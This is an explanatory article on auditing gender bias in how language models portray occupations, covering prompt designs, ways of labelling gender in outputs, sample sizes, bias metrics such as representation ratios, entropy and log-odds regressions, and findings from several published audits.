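Sentence completion is the most direct way to find a small minority, because the auditor reads the model's probabilities instead of waiting for a rare answer. If "he" has a probability of 0.001, one request is enough to see it. But some companies don't provide those probabilities.

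Lum, Anthis and colleagues ran into this limit with GPT-4 and Mixtral in *Bias in Language Models* (2025). They gave seven other models the name of a job followed by "is", then added up the probabilities of 11 male words and, separately, 11 female words coming next. They rescaled the two totals to add up to 1. This makes jobs easy to compare, but it can hide how rarely the model would use any of these words. If the next word is one of these only once in 1,000 times, the score describes only the split between male and female words in those rare cases.

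A structured profile puts gender in the same place in every answer, which makes counting easy. It suits an auditor studying personas, because designers ask for profiles in much this form. However, a gender field forces the model to state a gender, so the test can't show how often the model would otherwise have left gender out. The field may also prompt a model to balance its answers in a way it wouldn't in a story, although that is a guess. An auditor can check by running the same prompt with and without the field.

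GenderBench, a collection of tests for gender bias, includes a profile prompt with no gender field. The prompt is a request for help with a character in a novel who has a given trait, such as "is affectionate". GenderBench then counts the pronouns in the answer. Replacing the trait with "is an administrative assistant" would turn this into a prompt about an occupation.

Open stories are closer to what people ask chatbots to write, and they allow a model to leave gender out. Small details in the prompt can still affect the result. Gadhia and colleagues asked for a narrative about a worker and told the model to fill in missing details such as name, gender and ethnicity, which encouraged it to choose a gender. Their prompt also included whether the worker had attended university, and the odds that the worker was a woman were about twice as high for those who had. An auditor who adds such a detail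 to make a prompt sound natural should vary it or leave it out.

A realistic work task shows the auditor what a user would get. A company that plans to generate training manuals can ask for pages of one and count the male and female assistants in them. The answers are harder to score, since an email might have no name under it and a manual might describe six people. The result also applies only to that task.

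Some studies test decisions instead of portrayals. In *Hire Me or Not?*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built 73,500 prompts from an official list of occupations and questioned models over several rounds about occupational decisions. All the models showed gender stereotypes, but their preferences differed, and GPT-4o-mini favoured women. A test like this can reveal a risk of allocative harm but not erasure, because a model could treat male applicants fairly and still never invent a male assistant.

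### Do the short tests predict ordinary use?

Lum and colleagues call the usual benchmarks "trick tests", meaning contrived questions that have little to do with how people use models. They checked whether the results of one such test carried over to longer, more realistic tasks.

Their short test was the sentence completion described above, with the 40 WinoBias jobs. The realistic tasks were a bedtime story about a child who grows up to do the job, a persona of a worker who uses a product, and a paragraph for people learning English. They scored each model on each task by how far its answers were from an even split, whether it leaned towards men or women overall, and how closely it followed stereotypes. Then they compared the models' rankings.

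A rank correlation of 1 means that two tests put the models in the same order, and 0 means that the orders are unrelated. The nine correlations between the short test and the realistic tasks ranged from −0.39 to 0.57 and averaged 0.12. On the short test, the middle-sized version of Llama 2 was the least biased of three sizes. It was also the least biased in three of the nine realistic comparisons, the number expected by chance.

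Scores on one realistic task didn't predict scores on another either, with average correlations of 0.04 to 0.18. A model that does well on bedtime stories may do badly on personas. This is evidence against using any single score to measure how biased a model is, even one from a realistic task.

The low average is weaker evidence than it looks, because only seven models had results on the short test. With seven models, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.79 to be statistically significant, so a moderate link could easily have gone unnoticed. The models are also old, and the researchers wrote the realistic prompts themselves instead of collecting them from users. They conclude only that there isn't yet evidence that the standard benchmarks are reliable stand-ins for real use. An auditor who cares about training manuals should therefore test models on that task directly.

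The scores also depend on how a prompt is worded. Lum and colleagues rewrote each prompt in ten ways for the Llama 2 models, for example by changing "child" to "young person" in the bedtime story. The scores varied more across versions of the short test than across versions of any realistic task, possibly because rewording changes a larger share of a short prompt.

An average over several wordings can also mislead. If one wording produces 20 percent men and another produces none, the average is 10 percent, which matches the workforce, but people who use the second wording never see a male assistant. Auditors should report the result for each wording as well as the average.

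### Prompts in other languages

Most of these tests exist only in English. In *Gendered by Design*, a GENDER.ED article on a University of Edinburgh website, Jacqueline Rowe explains that this can leave biases in other languages undetected. *EuroGEST* (Rowe, Klimaszewski and colleagues, 2025) therefore extends an existing benchmark to 30 European languages.

EuroGEST contains about 71,000 sentences linked to 16 stereotypes, such as that women are neat or that men are leaders. The test compares two versions of a sentence that differ only in gender. In English, one version of "I vacuumed the entire house" ends with "she said" and the other with "he said". In Polish, the verb changes, from "odkurzyłam" for a woman to "odkurzyłem" for a man. The researchers recorded the probability that each of 24 models assigned to each version.

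The strongest stereotypes across all models and languages were that women are beautiful, empathetic and neat, and that men are leaders, strong, tough and professional. Larger models generally showed stronger stereotypes. EuroGEST tests traits, not jobs, so it can't show which gender a model gives an administrative assistant in Polish. Rowe and colleagues acknowledge that the stereotypes may reflect English-speaking countries more than the rest of Europe.

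Their work is still useful for translating occupational prompts. Of the 30 languages, 20 mark gender on nouns, verbs or adjectives, six mark it only on pronouns, and four do neither. An assistant in Polish is an "asystent" or an "asystentka", so a prompt that names the job already contains a masculine or feminine form. In Finnish, the pronoun "hän" covers both women and men, so an auditor can't identify gender by counting pronouns.

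Models also tend to prefer masculine forms in some languages, whatever the sentence is about. Rowe and colleagues explain that these forms are more common in the training data and often take fewer tokens. They therefore measured stereotyping by how much stronger the preference was in sentences about stereotypically male traits than in sentences about stereotypically female ones, rather than by the preference itself. An auditor of jobs can do the same by comparing sentences about electricians with sentences about administrative assistants in each language.

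### Reading gender from the text

After collecting the answers, the auditor labels each one as describing a woman, a man or someone whose gender the text doesn't state. This is easy when the answer is a profile with a gender field, though the auditor should check that the rest of the profile agrees with it. In other texts, the auditor relies on pronouns, titles such as "Ms", descriptions such as "a mother of two", and names.

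Counting pronouns is quick and easy to repeat. Lum and colleagues dropped texts with no gendered pronouns, then labelled a text male if more than half of its gendered pronouns were male, and female otherwise. By this rule, a text with three male and three female pronouns counts as female. A story about a male assistant and his female boss also counts as female if more of the pronouns refer to the boss. The rule works best on short texts about one person.

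Dropping texts without pronouns can distort the result too. Suppose a model writes 1,000 stories, of which 600 use "she", 20 use "he" and 380 use neither. Men are then 3 percent of the characters with a pronoun, but this leaves out the other 380 characters, some of whom may have male names like Robert.

"They" is harder still, because it can refer to one person or several, and a program that counts words can't distinguish the two. Even the pronoun-resolution programs that Rudinger and colleagues tested in 2018 linked "they" to the worker in only 1 to 50 percent of sentences, compared with 71 to 87 percent for male pronouns. An auditor who wants to know whether non-binary assistants ever appear will probably have to read the texts.

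A name can sometimes indicate gender when the rest of the answer doesn't. Most readers will take Linda for a woman, but Alex and Jordan could be any gender, and Andrea is usually a woman in the United States and a man in Italy. A list showing what share of people with each name are women can help, if it comes from the right country and the auditor leaves the uncertain names unlabelled.

For long or varied texts, researchers often use a second model as a classifier. Gadhia and colleagues had Flan-T5 XL use any clue in the text to classify the worker in each narrative as male, female or of unstated gender. They did this because counting pronouns would have failed on many of their narratives. In the set where the prompt stated a gender, 15.9 percent of the narratives were in the first person and had no gendered pronouns.

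They also used the same set to check the classifier, because they already knew the intended gender for each of the 9,600 narratives. The classifier's label matched the intended gender in 90.5 percent of cases, was "none" in 4.0 percent, and was the other gender in 5.5 percent. Some of the mismatches may have occurred because the model that wrote the narratives did not use the stated gender.

An accuracy of 90.5 percent can be too low for finding a small minority. Suppose that all 1,000 assistants are women and that the error rates are the same for women and men. The classifier would label about 55 of the women as men, and the auditor would report men when there were none. If the set contained 900 women and 100 men, the classifier would label about 50 women and 90 men as male, a total of 140 when the true number is 100.

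If the auditor knows the error rates, a simple formula removes this effect on average:

true share of men = (share labelled male − 0.055) / (0.905 − 0.055)

The formula converts a labelled share of 14 percent to a true share of 10 percent, and one of 5.5 percent to 0. But the error rates may differ between jobs, so the formula can't replace reading the texts. When few texts have the label "male", a person can read all of them, plus a random sample of the rest to check whether the classifier missed any men.

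The classifier could also be stereotyping. At least 11.9 percent of the narratives in the check had no gendered pronouns but still got a gender label, since only 4.0 percent were labelled "none". The classifier may have used names or descriptions, as the researchers intended, but a classifier that is itself a language model might also guess from the job title that an assistant is a woman. Researchers could test this by replacing "administrative assistant" with "worker" before labelling the texts and seeing whether the labels change.

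Human readers make mistakes as well. When pairs of translators checked the gender labels for EuroGEST, they disagreed with each other on 3 percent of the sentences. Two people should therefore label the same sample separately, without seeing the classifier's labels, and then discuss the cases where they differ.

### How many answers to collect

If the true share of men among a model's assistants is s, the probability that n answers include no men is (1 − s)ⁿ. When s is 10 percent, this probability is 35 percent for 10 answers and 4 percent for 30.

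If a set of n answers contains no men, an auditor can set the same formula, (1 − s)ⁿ, equal to 0.05 and solve for s. The result is the largest share of men that would still produce such a set at least 5 percent of the time. For large sets, it is close to 3 divided by n.

| Answers | Chance of no men if the true share is 10% | Upper limit on the share of men if none appear |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 35% | 26% |
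| 20 | 12% | 14% |
| 30 | 4% | 9.5% |
| 100 | 0.003% | 3% |
| 300 | Practically zero | 1% |
| 1,000 | Practically zero | 0.3% |

Thirty answers are barely enough to show that a model doesn't match the workforce, while 300 answers without a man put the share of men below about 1 percent. Lum and colleagues collected 30 texts per job and task from some models and 64 from others. Gadhia and colleagues collected 20 per combination of prompt, training stage and temperature. Both teams wanted averages over many jobs or settings, and their samples are reasonable for that, but they are too small to show that men have disappeared from one job.

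Testing many jobs makes small samples riskier. Suppose an auditor tests 20 jobs with 30 answers each, and each answer has a 10 percent chance of showing the minority gender for that job. The chance that the minority is missing from at least one job is 58 percent. If the auditor reported only a job where this happened, the reported absence would be due to chance.

Kotek and colleagues got the same answer all three times for 90 percent of their questions, and suggested that asking once might have been enough. That is reasonable for finding a model's usual answer but not for finding a minority, because an answer that comes up one time in ten will be missing from three attempts 73 percent of the time.

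Estimating a share takes more answers than showing that it isn't zero. If 10 percent of the answers are about men, the margin of error is about 3.4 percentage points with 300 answers and 1.9 points with 1,000, so even 1,000 answers are barely enough to distinguish 10 percent from the 8.1 percent in the BLS table.

All these calculations assume that the answers are independent, so each request needs a fresh conversation, as in the audit by van der Linden and colleagues. In a shared chat, the model might balance out the earlier profiles or copy them. Asking for ten assistant profiles at once has the same problem. The auditor should also switch off any feature that carries information from one chat to the next.

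More repeats can't make up for a narrow choice of prompts, since 300 answers to one prompt only show how the model responds to that prompt. With 1,000 requests, it is usually better to collect 100 answers to each of ten wordings than 1,000 answers to one. If no men appear in the 100 answers to one wording, their share there is probably below 3 percent, and the answers to the other nine show whether the problem is limited to that wording.

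## Calculating how far the output departs from the standard

After counting the women and men in the answers, the auditor can measure bias with several formulas, which can give very different impressions of the same answers. In the administrative assistant example, one formula gives an error of 10 points out of 100, while another shows that no men are left. The calculations here use the workforce as the standard, but an auditor can use any other target.

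### Four measures for one job

The simplest measure is the difference in percentage points:

difference = output share − reference share

For women the difference is 100 − 90 = +10 points, and for men it is 0 − 10 = −10 points. With two genders, the differences are always equal in size and opposite in sign.

The representation ratio divides the shares instead of subtracting them:

ratio = output share / reference share

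Another measure is the ratio of a group's share of the output to its share in the standard, where 1 means the two match. If women hold 90% of a job but make up 100% of the output, their ratio is 100/90, or 1.11, and the ratio for men is 0/10, or 0. Shieh, Vassel and colleagues used this measure in *Laissez-Faire Harms* (2024) to compare characters in stories from five models with the US population. Non-binary characters had a ratio of 0.10, so they appeared about a tenth as often as census figures would imply. The gap would look tiny in percentage points because the group is a small part of the population.

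The top-1 share, or the proportion of people with the most common gender, is 100 percent for assistants in the model's outputs and 90 percent for assistants in the workforce.

Entropy measures variety. If w is the share of women and m is the share of men,

entropy = −(w × log₂ w + m × log₂ m)

The workforce has an entropy of −(0.9 × −0.152 + 0.1 × −3.322), or 0.469 bits. The model's output has an entropy of 0, because every profile has the same gender. (By convention, 0 × log₂ 0 counts as 0.)

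The table applies all four measures to five possible sets of 1,000 assistants.

| Output | Difference for women | Ratio for men | Top-1 share | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 900 women, 100 men | 0 points | 1.0 | 90% | 0.469 bits |
| 990 women, 10 men | +9 points | 0.1 | 99% | 0.081 bits |
| 1,000 women | +10 points | 0 | 100% | 0 bits |
| 500 women, 500 men | −40 points | 5.0 | 50% | 1 bit |
| 100 women, 900 men | −80 points | 9.0 | 90% | 0.469 bits |

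In the last row, the model has swapped the shares of men and women in the workforce, yet its top-1 share and entropy match the workforce's exactly. Neither measure shows which gender is in the majority, so an auditor has to state that separately. With only two genders, either measure can be calculated from the other, so entropy is more useful when there are three or more categories.

### Why 10 points looks small

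A group's shortfall in percentage points can't be larger than its reference share. Men are 10 percent of the assistants in the example, so their largest possible shortfall is 10 points. Medical secretaries are 98.4 percent women in the official figures, so a model could leave out every man and be wrong by only 1.6 points.

The same 10-point difference can also be much milder. If a job is half women and a model portrays it as 60 percent women, the difference is again +10 points, but men have a ratio of 0.8, meaning their portrayed share is four-fifths of their actual share. Van der Linden, Kumar and colleagues (2025) make a similar point about race in *Race and Gender in LLM-Generated Personas*, a version of their audit of 41 occupations. Black workers were underrepresented by 9 points on average and White workers by 31, but the 9 points were a far larger fraction of Black workers' actual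 share than the 31 points were of White workers'.

Verbal labels can make the problem worse. Van der Linden and colleagues call a shift of 3 to 10 points "moderate" and anything above 10 "strong." They use these labels for a model's overall tendency. An auditor who applied them to a single job would call the disappearance of every male assistant a moderate effect.

The ratio is unstable for very small groups. In 100 profiles of medical secretaries, three men would give a ratio of 1.9 and no men a ratio of 0, and chance could easily produce either result. The ratio also can't be calculated when the reference share is zero, as it is for women among bricklayers in the official table. It barely changes for a large majority, so the auditor should report the minority's ratio.

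### How errors cancel across jobs

Suppose the auditor adds a second hypothetical job, in which 10 percent of the workers are women, and the model portrays every worker as a man. The difference for women is +10 percentage points among the assistants and −10 percentage points in the second job.

mean signed error = (10 + (−10)) / 2 = 0 points

mean absolute error = (10 + 10) / 2 = 10 points

The minority is missing from the profiles for both jobs, but the two errors cancel, so the signed average is zero. Pooling the profiles also hides the errors, because women are half of the 2,000 invented workers, just as they are half of the combined workforce if the jobs are the same size. The absolute average avoids this cancellation by ignoring the direction of each error.

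*More Women, Same Stereotypes* uses a signed average. It subtracts the real share of men from the generated share for each of 106 occupations and takes the mean. The result for GPT-4o was −19 points, which correctly shows that the model generated too few men overall. However, a signed average equals the model's average share minus the average reference share, so it does not show whether the model gave each job the right share. If 10% of assistants and 90% of workers in a second job were men, a model that made every assistant a man and every worker in the second job a woman would score zero, despite an error of 90 points on each job. For the same reason, replacing the labour statistics with people's ratings of the jobs lowered every model's average in the paper by the same 5.4 points.

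The paper also reports Kendall's tau, which compares the order of the jobs. It is the proportion of job pairs in the right order minus the proportion in the wrong order. Tau is useful for checking whether a model that over-represents women still treats some jobs as more female than others, but it can't detect erasure. In the two-job example, the assistants are the more female group in both the workforce and the output, so tau is 1, the best possible score.

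Cramér's V, a standard statistic for the association between two sets of categories, is limited in a different way, because it doesn't compare the output with the workforce. It runs from 0, when gender doesn't depend on the job, to 1, when the job determines gender completely. *When LLMs Imagine People* (Cao, Thomas and Acuna Agost, 2026) used a normalised version to audit 120,000 personas from 12 models. In the two-job example, V is 0.8 in the workforce and 1 in the output, so the auditor needs the workforce figure to interpret the model's score. If the model made everyone in both jobs a woman, V couldn't register the loss of the men, because gender wouldn't vary and there would be no association to measure.

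Chance errors can't cancel in the absolute average, so even a model that matches the workforce will score above zero. For a job that is 90 percent women, the average error from chance alone is about 4 points with 30 profiles and less than 1 point with 1,000.

### Separating a shift from exaggeration

An average absolute gap of 10 points could mean that the model overstates the share of women in every job or that it exaggerates the majority in each one. With dozens of jobs, the auditor can distinguish between the two by using regression to fit a line or curve that relates the model's shares to the workforce shares.

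These regressions usually use log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds. A share of 50 percent has odds of 1 to 1 and log-odds of 0. A share of 90 percent has odds of 9 to 1 and log-odds of 2.20, and a share of 10 percent has log-odds of −2.20. The simplest version is

log-odds of output share = a + b × log-odds of workforce share

If the output matches the workforce in every job, a is 0 and b is 1. In the earlier example of two jobs with 90 and 20 percent women, squaring the odds in both jobs, as a strong preference for typical text might do, gives a = 0 and b = 2, which is pure exaggeration. Multiplying the odds of a woman by 4 in both jobs gives a = 1.39 (the logarithm of 4) and b = 1, which is a pure shift.

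Kay, Matuszek and Munson, in *Unequal Representation and Gender Stereotypes in Image Search Results for Occupations* (2015), fitted this model to Google image results for 45 occupations. They also fitted a second model that used the workforce share itself, instead of its log-odds, as the predictor. The second model produces an S-shaped curve, with output shares pulled towards 0 and 100 percent. It fitted somewhat better, which they took as evidence of exaggeration, although the advantage was not quite significant (p = 0.06). They estimated the shift at the point on the curve where women are 50 percent of the workforce. The log-odds there were −0.26, or about 44 percent women in the images.

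Van der Linden and colleagues use the S-shaped version:

log-odds of output share = α + β × (workforce share − median workforce share)

The median share of women in their 41 occupations is about 36 percent. At that point the expression in brackets is zero, so α gives the log-odds of the output share for a job in the middle of the range. For the four models pooled together, α is −0.85. To convert this by hand:

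1. Turn the log-odds into odds: e^(−0.85) = 0.427, or 0.427 women for each man.
2. Turn the odds into a share: 0.427 / (1 + 0.427) = 0.299, or 29.9 percent.
3. Subtract the workforce share: 29.9 − 36.0 = −6.1 points.

A job that is 36 percent women in reality is therefore about 30 percent women in the pooled output, according to the fitted curve.

The sign of α is easy to misread because zero log-odds means 50 percent women, while an output that matched the workforce at the median would have an α of −0.58. GPT-4's α of −0.13 is negative, but it converts to 46.7 percent women, which is 10.7 points above the workforce share. The significance tests that van der Linden and colleagues report for α also compare it with zero, so they test whether women make up half of the output at the median rather than whether the output matches the workforce.

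### What the slope means

The slope, β, is 13.26 for the pooled models. It gives the change in log-odds if the workforce share rose from 0 to 1, so a rise of 10 percentage points adds 1.33 and multiplies the odds of a woman by about 3.8. For a job that is 90 percent women, the curve gives

−0.85 + 13.26 × (0.90 − 0.36) = 6.31

These are odds of about 550 to 1, or roughly two men in 1,000 profiles. For a job that is 10 percent women, the same calculation gives about 13 women in 1,000. Individual jobs can be far from the curve, but the curve shows how a small minority can almost disappear, whether it is men or women.

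In the simpler log-odds regression, a slope of 1 is a perfect match with the workforce. Here, the matching value of β depends on the share of women in the job. It is about 4.3 near a job with 36 percent women and about 11 near one with 90 percent, so a β of 13.26 doesn't mean that the model exaggerates thirteenfold.

The researchers therefore also report a "slope deviation", measured from a parity value of 1, which is +0.17 for the pooled models. They don't print the formula for the conversion, but their figures closely match the average slope of the fitted curve in plain percentages, over the range of workforce shares in the sample, minus 1. If that is the formula, the output share rises by an average of 1.17 percentage points for each point in the workforce share.

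If that is the formula, the slope deviation can't get very large, because the output share can't rise by more than 100 points. If the workforce shares in a sample span 80 points, the average slope can't exceed 100/80, or 1.25. Even if a model showed only men in every job below some cut-off and only women in every job above it, its slope deviation would be at most +0.25, which counts as small under the paper's labels. So for gender, a small slope deviation is poor evidence that a model stereotypes little, and β or the job-by-job shares are a better guide.

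The S shape of the curve isn't evidence of exaggeration by itself either. Log-odds that rise in a straight line always form an S-shaped curve when converted to percentages, so fitting the formula would produce one from almost any data. The evidence has to come from the steepness of the curve or, as in the study by Kay and colleagues, from a comparison with a model that has no S shape.

The estimates also depend on the fitting method. Van der Linden and colleagues prefer a robust regression, which gives less weight to jobs with unusually high or low workforce shares. For Gemini, this method produces a shift of −7.6 points. The ordinary regression in their appendix produces an α of −0.52, which converts to a shift of about +1.4 points, so the direction changes. The pooled shift of −6.1 points is also fragile, because three of the four models have positive shifts when fitted separately. An auditor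 should compare both methods before concluding that a model under-represents women.

### Shares of exactly 0 or 100 percent

Log-odds don't exist for a set of 1,000 women and no men, because the odds are 1,000 to 0. A common workaround adds 0.5 to each count. The odds become 1,000.5 to 0.5, with log-odds of 7.6. If the auditor had collected only 100 profiles, all women, the log-odds would be 5.3. The difference comes entirely from the number of profiles, and the model could be the same in both cases.

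A logistic regression avoids this step by fitting the curve to the counts directly, but erasure can still distort it. If a model shows only men in jobs below some share of women in the workforce and only women in jobs above it, a steeper curve always fits better, so the slope has no finite value. DeepSeek comes fairly close to this, since all its profiles in the typical occupation had the same gender. Its slope is 11.5 in the ordinary regression and 27.6 in the robust one. These values show that the curve is steep, but their exact size means little. The auditor should separately count the jobs in which the model's profiles are 0 or 100 percent women.

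### Amplification of the training data

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Men Also Like Shopping*, published a year before WinoBias, compared a system's output with its training data instead of the workforce. The photo-labelling example about cooking described earlier comes from their work. Their bias score is a simple share:

bias score = images of the activity with one gender / images of the activity with either gender

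For women and cooking, the score was 0.66 in the training data and 0.84 in the predictions, so the system amplified the bias by 0.18. For two genders, Zhao and colleagues take the gender with more than half of each activity's training images, subtract its training score from its predicted score, and average the differences across activities.

The average across 212 activities was 0.05, which again looks small. But for "tuning", men were 87.8 percent of the people in the training images and 100 percent of those in the predictions, so the minority of 12 percent disappeared, as in the administrative assistant example.

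The score follows the majority gender in each job, so the errors in the two-job example don't cancel out. If the training data matched the workforce, the amplification would be 0.10 for women among the assistants and 0.10 for men in the second job, an average of 0.10. Errors can still cancel if the model exaggerates the majority in one job and reduces it in another.

*Directional Bias Amplification* (Wang and Russakovsky, 2021) found a flaw in how the score identifies a stereotype. The score treats an object as male if men are in more than half of its images, even when men are more than half of the people in the data set. In one of the collections that Zhao and colleagues used, men were 71 percent of the people but only 56 percent of those pictured with ovens. Ovens were therefore associated with women, but the score classed them as male. When the trained system lowered men's share of the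 people pictured with ovens by another 10 percentage points, the score recorded a reduction in bias, although the system had strengthened the association with women.

The corrected version checks whether a gender and an object occur together more often than they would by chance, given how common each is:

- If they do, amplification = predicted share − training share.
- If they don't, amplification = training share − predicted share.

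It then averages over all pairs of gender and object. The fall in men with ovens now counts as amplification, as it should.

The original score combines errors in guessing a person's gender from an object with errors in guessing the object from the person's gender. Wang and Russakovsky also separate these two kinds of error. With an occupational prompt, the model guesses only gender.

Their reanalysis also shows that most of the apparent exaggeration of stereotypes about particular objects was a general shift toward predicting men. The original system predicted "man" for 75.6 percent of images, when the true figure was 71.2 percent. Once they adjusted its cut-off to predict the right overall number of men, average amplification, measured with the original score, fell from 0.040 to 0.001.

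### Training data and the workforce

A model can reproduce its training data exactly and still be far from the workforce. The two comparisons are linked by simple addition:

output − workforce = (output − training data) + (training data − workforce)

Suppose that women are 97 percent of the administrative assistants in the training text. A model that portrays 100 percent of administrative assistants as women has amplified the imbalance in the text by 3 points, and the other 7 points of its difference from the workforce were already in the text. A model trained on the news collection that Rudinger and colleagues used, which rarely mentioned female managers, could have an amplification score of zero and still show far too few female managers.

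Most auditors can measure only the total departure from the standard, because developers of commercial models rarely release their training data. Anyone who claims that a model "amplifies" bias should therefore state what they are comparing its output with.

Wang and Russakovsky showed how much the choice of baseline matters by comparing the same outputs about jobs and pronouns with four baselines. The outputs came from FitBERT, an older program that fills in missing words. In the job-to-gender direction, amplification was 0.137 against an even split between "he" and "she", 0.091 against an even split that included "they", and 0.037 against English Wikipedia. Against US labour statistics it was −0.125, which means no amplification. Yet FitBERT clearly favoured "he" overall, which exaggerated the imbalance in some jobs and reduced it in others, and the average combined these opposite effects.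 Wang and Russakovsky therefore recommend publishing the result for each pair as well as the total.

### The numbers an audit should report

An audit of gender in several jobs needs to report at least five results. The table lists them for the two-job example, with 1,000 profiles per job.

| Result | Two-job example | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Counts and reference share for each job | 1,000 women and no men, against 90% women; no women and 1,000 men, against 10% women | Readers can check the audit or apply another standard |
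| Minority's representation ratio in each job | 0 and 0 | How much of the minority is left |
| Mean signed error for women | 0 points | Whether the model favours one gender overall |
| Mean absolute error | 10 points | The typical size of the error, in either direction |
| Jobs with no one from the minority | 2 of 2 | How widespread erasure is |

The counts should include profiles that state no gender. Readers can calculate the percentage-point difference, top-1 share and entropy from the counts, so an audit doesn't need separate columns for them. A regression is worth adding when there are dozens of jobs with a wide range of workforce shares. A straight line fits any two points exactly, so a regression on only two jobs can't show how well a line describes the data.

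## What audits of language models have found

*Bias Out-of-the-Box* (Kirk, Jun and colleagues, 2021) tested GPT-2, then the most downloaded text generator on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. The researchers had it complete openings such as "The woman works as a" with a job. Eight jobs made up half of the answers about women, compared with 16 for men. The five most common jobs for women, led by waitress and nurse, made up 41 percent of the answers about women, while the five largest jobs for women in US labour statistics employ 17 percent of working women. Within a given job, however, GPT-2's gender split was usually less extreme than the workforce's. On average, its share of women was 8.7 percentage points too high in jobs where women are under 25 percent of workers, and 6.5 points too low in jobs where they are over 75 percent. The researchers used equal numbers of prompts about men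 and women, so their test couldn't show which gender GPT-2 would write about if the prompt left it open.

### Four models and 41 jobs

Later audits mostly give a model an occupation and count the genders in its responses. In their audit, van der Linden and colleagues report over 1.5 million personas, though their figures for each model and occupation add up to about 1.27 million. Either total is large enough to measure how often the minority gender appears in each of the 41 occupations.

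Gender varied far less within jobs in the models' profiles than in the workforce. One gender made up more than 90 percent of the profiles in 31 of 41 occupations for GPT-4 and in 20 for Gemini. Mean entropy, which is higher when the genders in a job are more evenly mixed, was 0.66 bits for the workforce across the 41 occupations, equivalent to a job where 83 percent of workers have the same gender. It was 0.45 bits for Gemini (equivalent to a majority of about 90 percent), 0.30 for GPT-4 (95 percent), and 0.15 for Mistral (98 percent). DeepSeek was between GPT-4 and Mistral.

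The table compares these models. The shifts are in percentage points for a job with the median share of women, and come from the paper's robust and ordinary regressions. The last two columns are calculated from the coefficients in the paper's appendix, and the final column applies each model's two fitted curves to a job that is 90 percent women.

| Model | Median top-1 share | Shift for women, robust | Shift for women, ordinary | Men in 1,000 profiles for a 90% female job |
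|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 1.00 | +9.1 | +9.8 | 0 to 2 |
| Mistral-medium | 1.00 | +6.9 | +10.3 | 0 to 7 |
| GPT-4 | 0.99 | +10.7 | +10.6 | 0 to 5 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 0.89 | −7.6 | +1.4 | 60 to 118 |

By these curves, Gemini's outputs would include most or all of the 100 men in the administrative assistant example, while the other three models' outputs would include almost none of them. A curve describes the general trend across jobs, so the true number for any one job could be quite different.

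In 27 of the 164 combinations of model and job, the majority gender in the model's outputs was the opposite of the one in the workforce. Twenty of these reversals were towards women and seven towards men. Half of the reversals towards women came from three jobs. All four models made most chefs women, and three of the four did the same for chemists and doctors. Women are 46 percent of doctors, so a small shift is enough to reverse the male majority. Gemini's reversals for software developers and engineers were much larger. Women are 20 percent of software developers and 15 percent of engineers in the workforce, but 85 percent and 78 percent in Gemini's outputs.

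Women were most over-represented in professional jobs such as engineer, software developer, author and biologist, and men among truck drivers, construction workers and electricians. Mickel and colleagues found a similar division with different models and prompts. Women were the majority in most jobs that men dominate in reality, but their share of technicians, plumbers, janitors and carpenters barely changed between older and newer models.

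The audit's overall figure for women is less reliable than these results. The pooled shift is −6.1 points, but three of the four models had positive shifts, and the four separate shifts average +4.8 points. DeepSeek supplied far fewer profiles than the others, but weighting the models by their number of profiles still gives an average of about +3.5 points. The minus sign therefore seems to come from how the pooled curve was fitted. The paper describes women as underrepresented when discussing the pooled regression, but as overrepresented in its conclusion.

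The positive shifts are uncertain too. All four are positive in the ordinary regressions, but each is less than two standard errors from a match with the workforce, so chance differences between the 41 jobs could explain them. Any claim based on this audit that models show too many women, or too few, relies on its weakest result. The lack of variety within jobs is a much firmer finding, because it comes directly from the counts, without a fitted curve.

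Gemini's results for race also show that a model can collapse on one trait and not on another. Its profiles varied by race and ethnicity almost as much as the workforce does, with a mean entropy of 1.26 bits against the workforce's 1.32. But the average hides near-total collapse in particular jobs, such as housekeeping, where 99.9 percent of Gemini's profiles were Hispanic.

Van der Linden and colleagues warn that a company may not recover the missing workers by buying personas from several providers, because three of the four models tend to make the same choices. If each of those three makes every administrative assistant a woman, combining their outputs yields more personas but still no male administrative assistants.

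### More women, in a familiar order

*More Women, Same Stereotypes* describes a less rigid test. The researchers asked ten models for the opening of a story about a worker in a given job, including the main character's full name. They ran the request in 75 separate sessions for each of 106 jobs, then used software to infer the character's gender from the name. The software's results matched their hand labels for 98.8 percent of a sample of 3,000 stories. The models included GPT-4o, several versions of Gemini, and smaller models such as Llama 3.2 3B.

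Men were much rarer in these stories than in the actual workforce. The median share of men across the 106 jobs is 47.3 percent in the labour statistics, but in the stories it was under 20 percent for every model and under 10 percent for some models. Jobs that people see as neutral or slightly male, such as lawyer, were often mostly female in the stories.

The order of the jobs changed much less. The researchers compared each model's ranking, from the most female job to the most male, with one based on the labour statistics and one based on a 2003 study in which people rated how strongly they associated each job with men or women. All ten models' rankings agreed more closely with the ratings than with the statistics.

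The difference is modest, however. Averaged over the ten models, Kendall's tau is 0.65 for the ratings and 0.56 for the labour statistics. If ties are ignored, this means the ratings put about 82 percent of job pairs in the same order as the models do, and the statistics about 78 percent.

Part of that difference may come from how the two lists group jobs. The official table has one figure for "writers and authors", while people rated "writer" and "author" separately. Jobs that share a figure are tied in the official statistics, which limits how closely those statistics can match a ranking that separates them. The ratings are also 20 years older than the labour figures. Models learn from text written over many years, so agreement with the ratings could partly reflect who did these jobs in the past.

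### An audit in Chinese that found fewer women

A 2026 audit of DeepSeek V3 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 found that women's overall share across 72 occupations was lower in the models' answers than in China's census. For each occupation, the models filled the gap in 20 workplace sentences, such as one about a senior worker mentoring a new employee, with the Chinese word for "he" or "she". The researchers repeated the set 1,000 times per occupation, which gave 2.88 million answers from the two models.

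Averaged over the 72 occupations, women are 46.6 percent of workers in the census, 44.3 percent in Qwen's answers and 40.6 percent in DeepSeek's. For a job that is exactly half women, the researchers estimated that Qwen's answers would be 43 percent women and DeepSeek's 48 percent. DeepSeek's estimate isn't clearly below half, because its margin of error runs from 44 to 53 percent.

Both models also exaggerated existing majorities. Qwen mainly raised women's share of jobs where women are already the majority. For example, women are 73 percent of accountants in the census but were 92 percent in Qwen's answers. DeepSeek mainly lowered women's share of jobs where men are the majority, for example from 47 to 31 percent of warehouse keepers.

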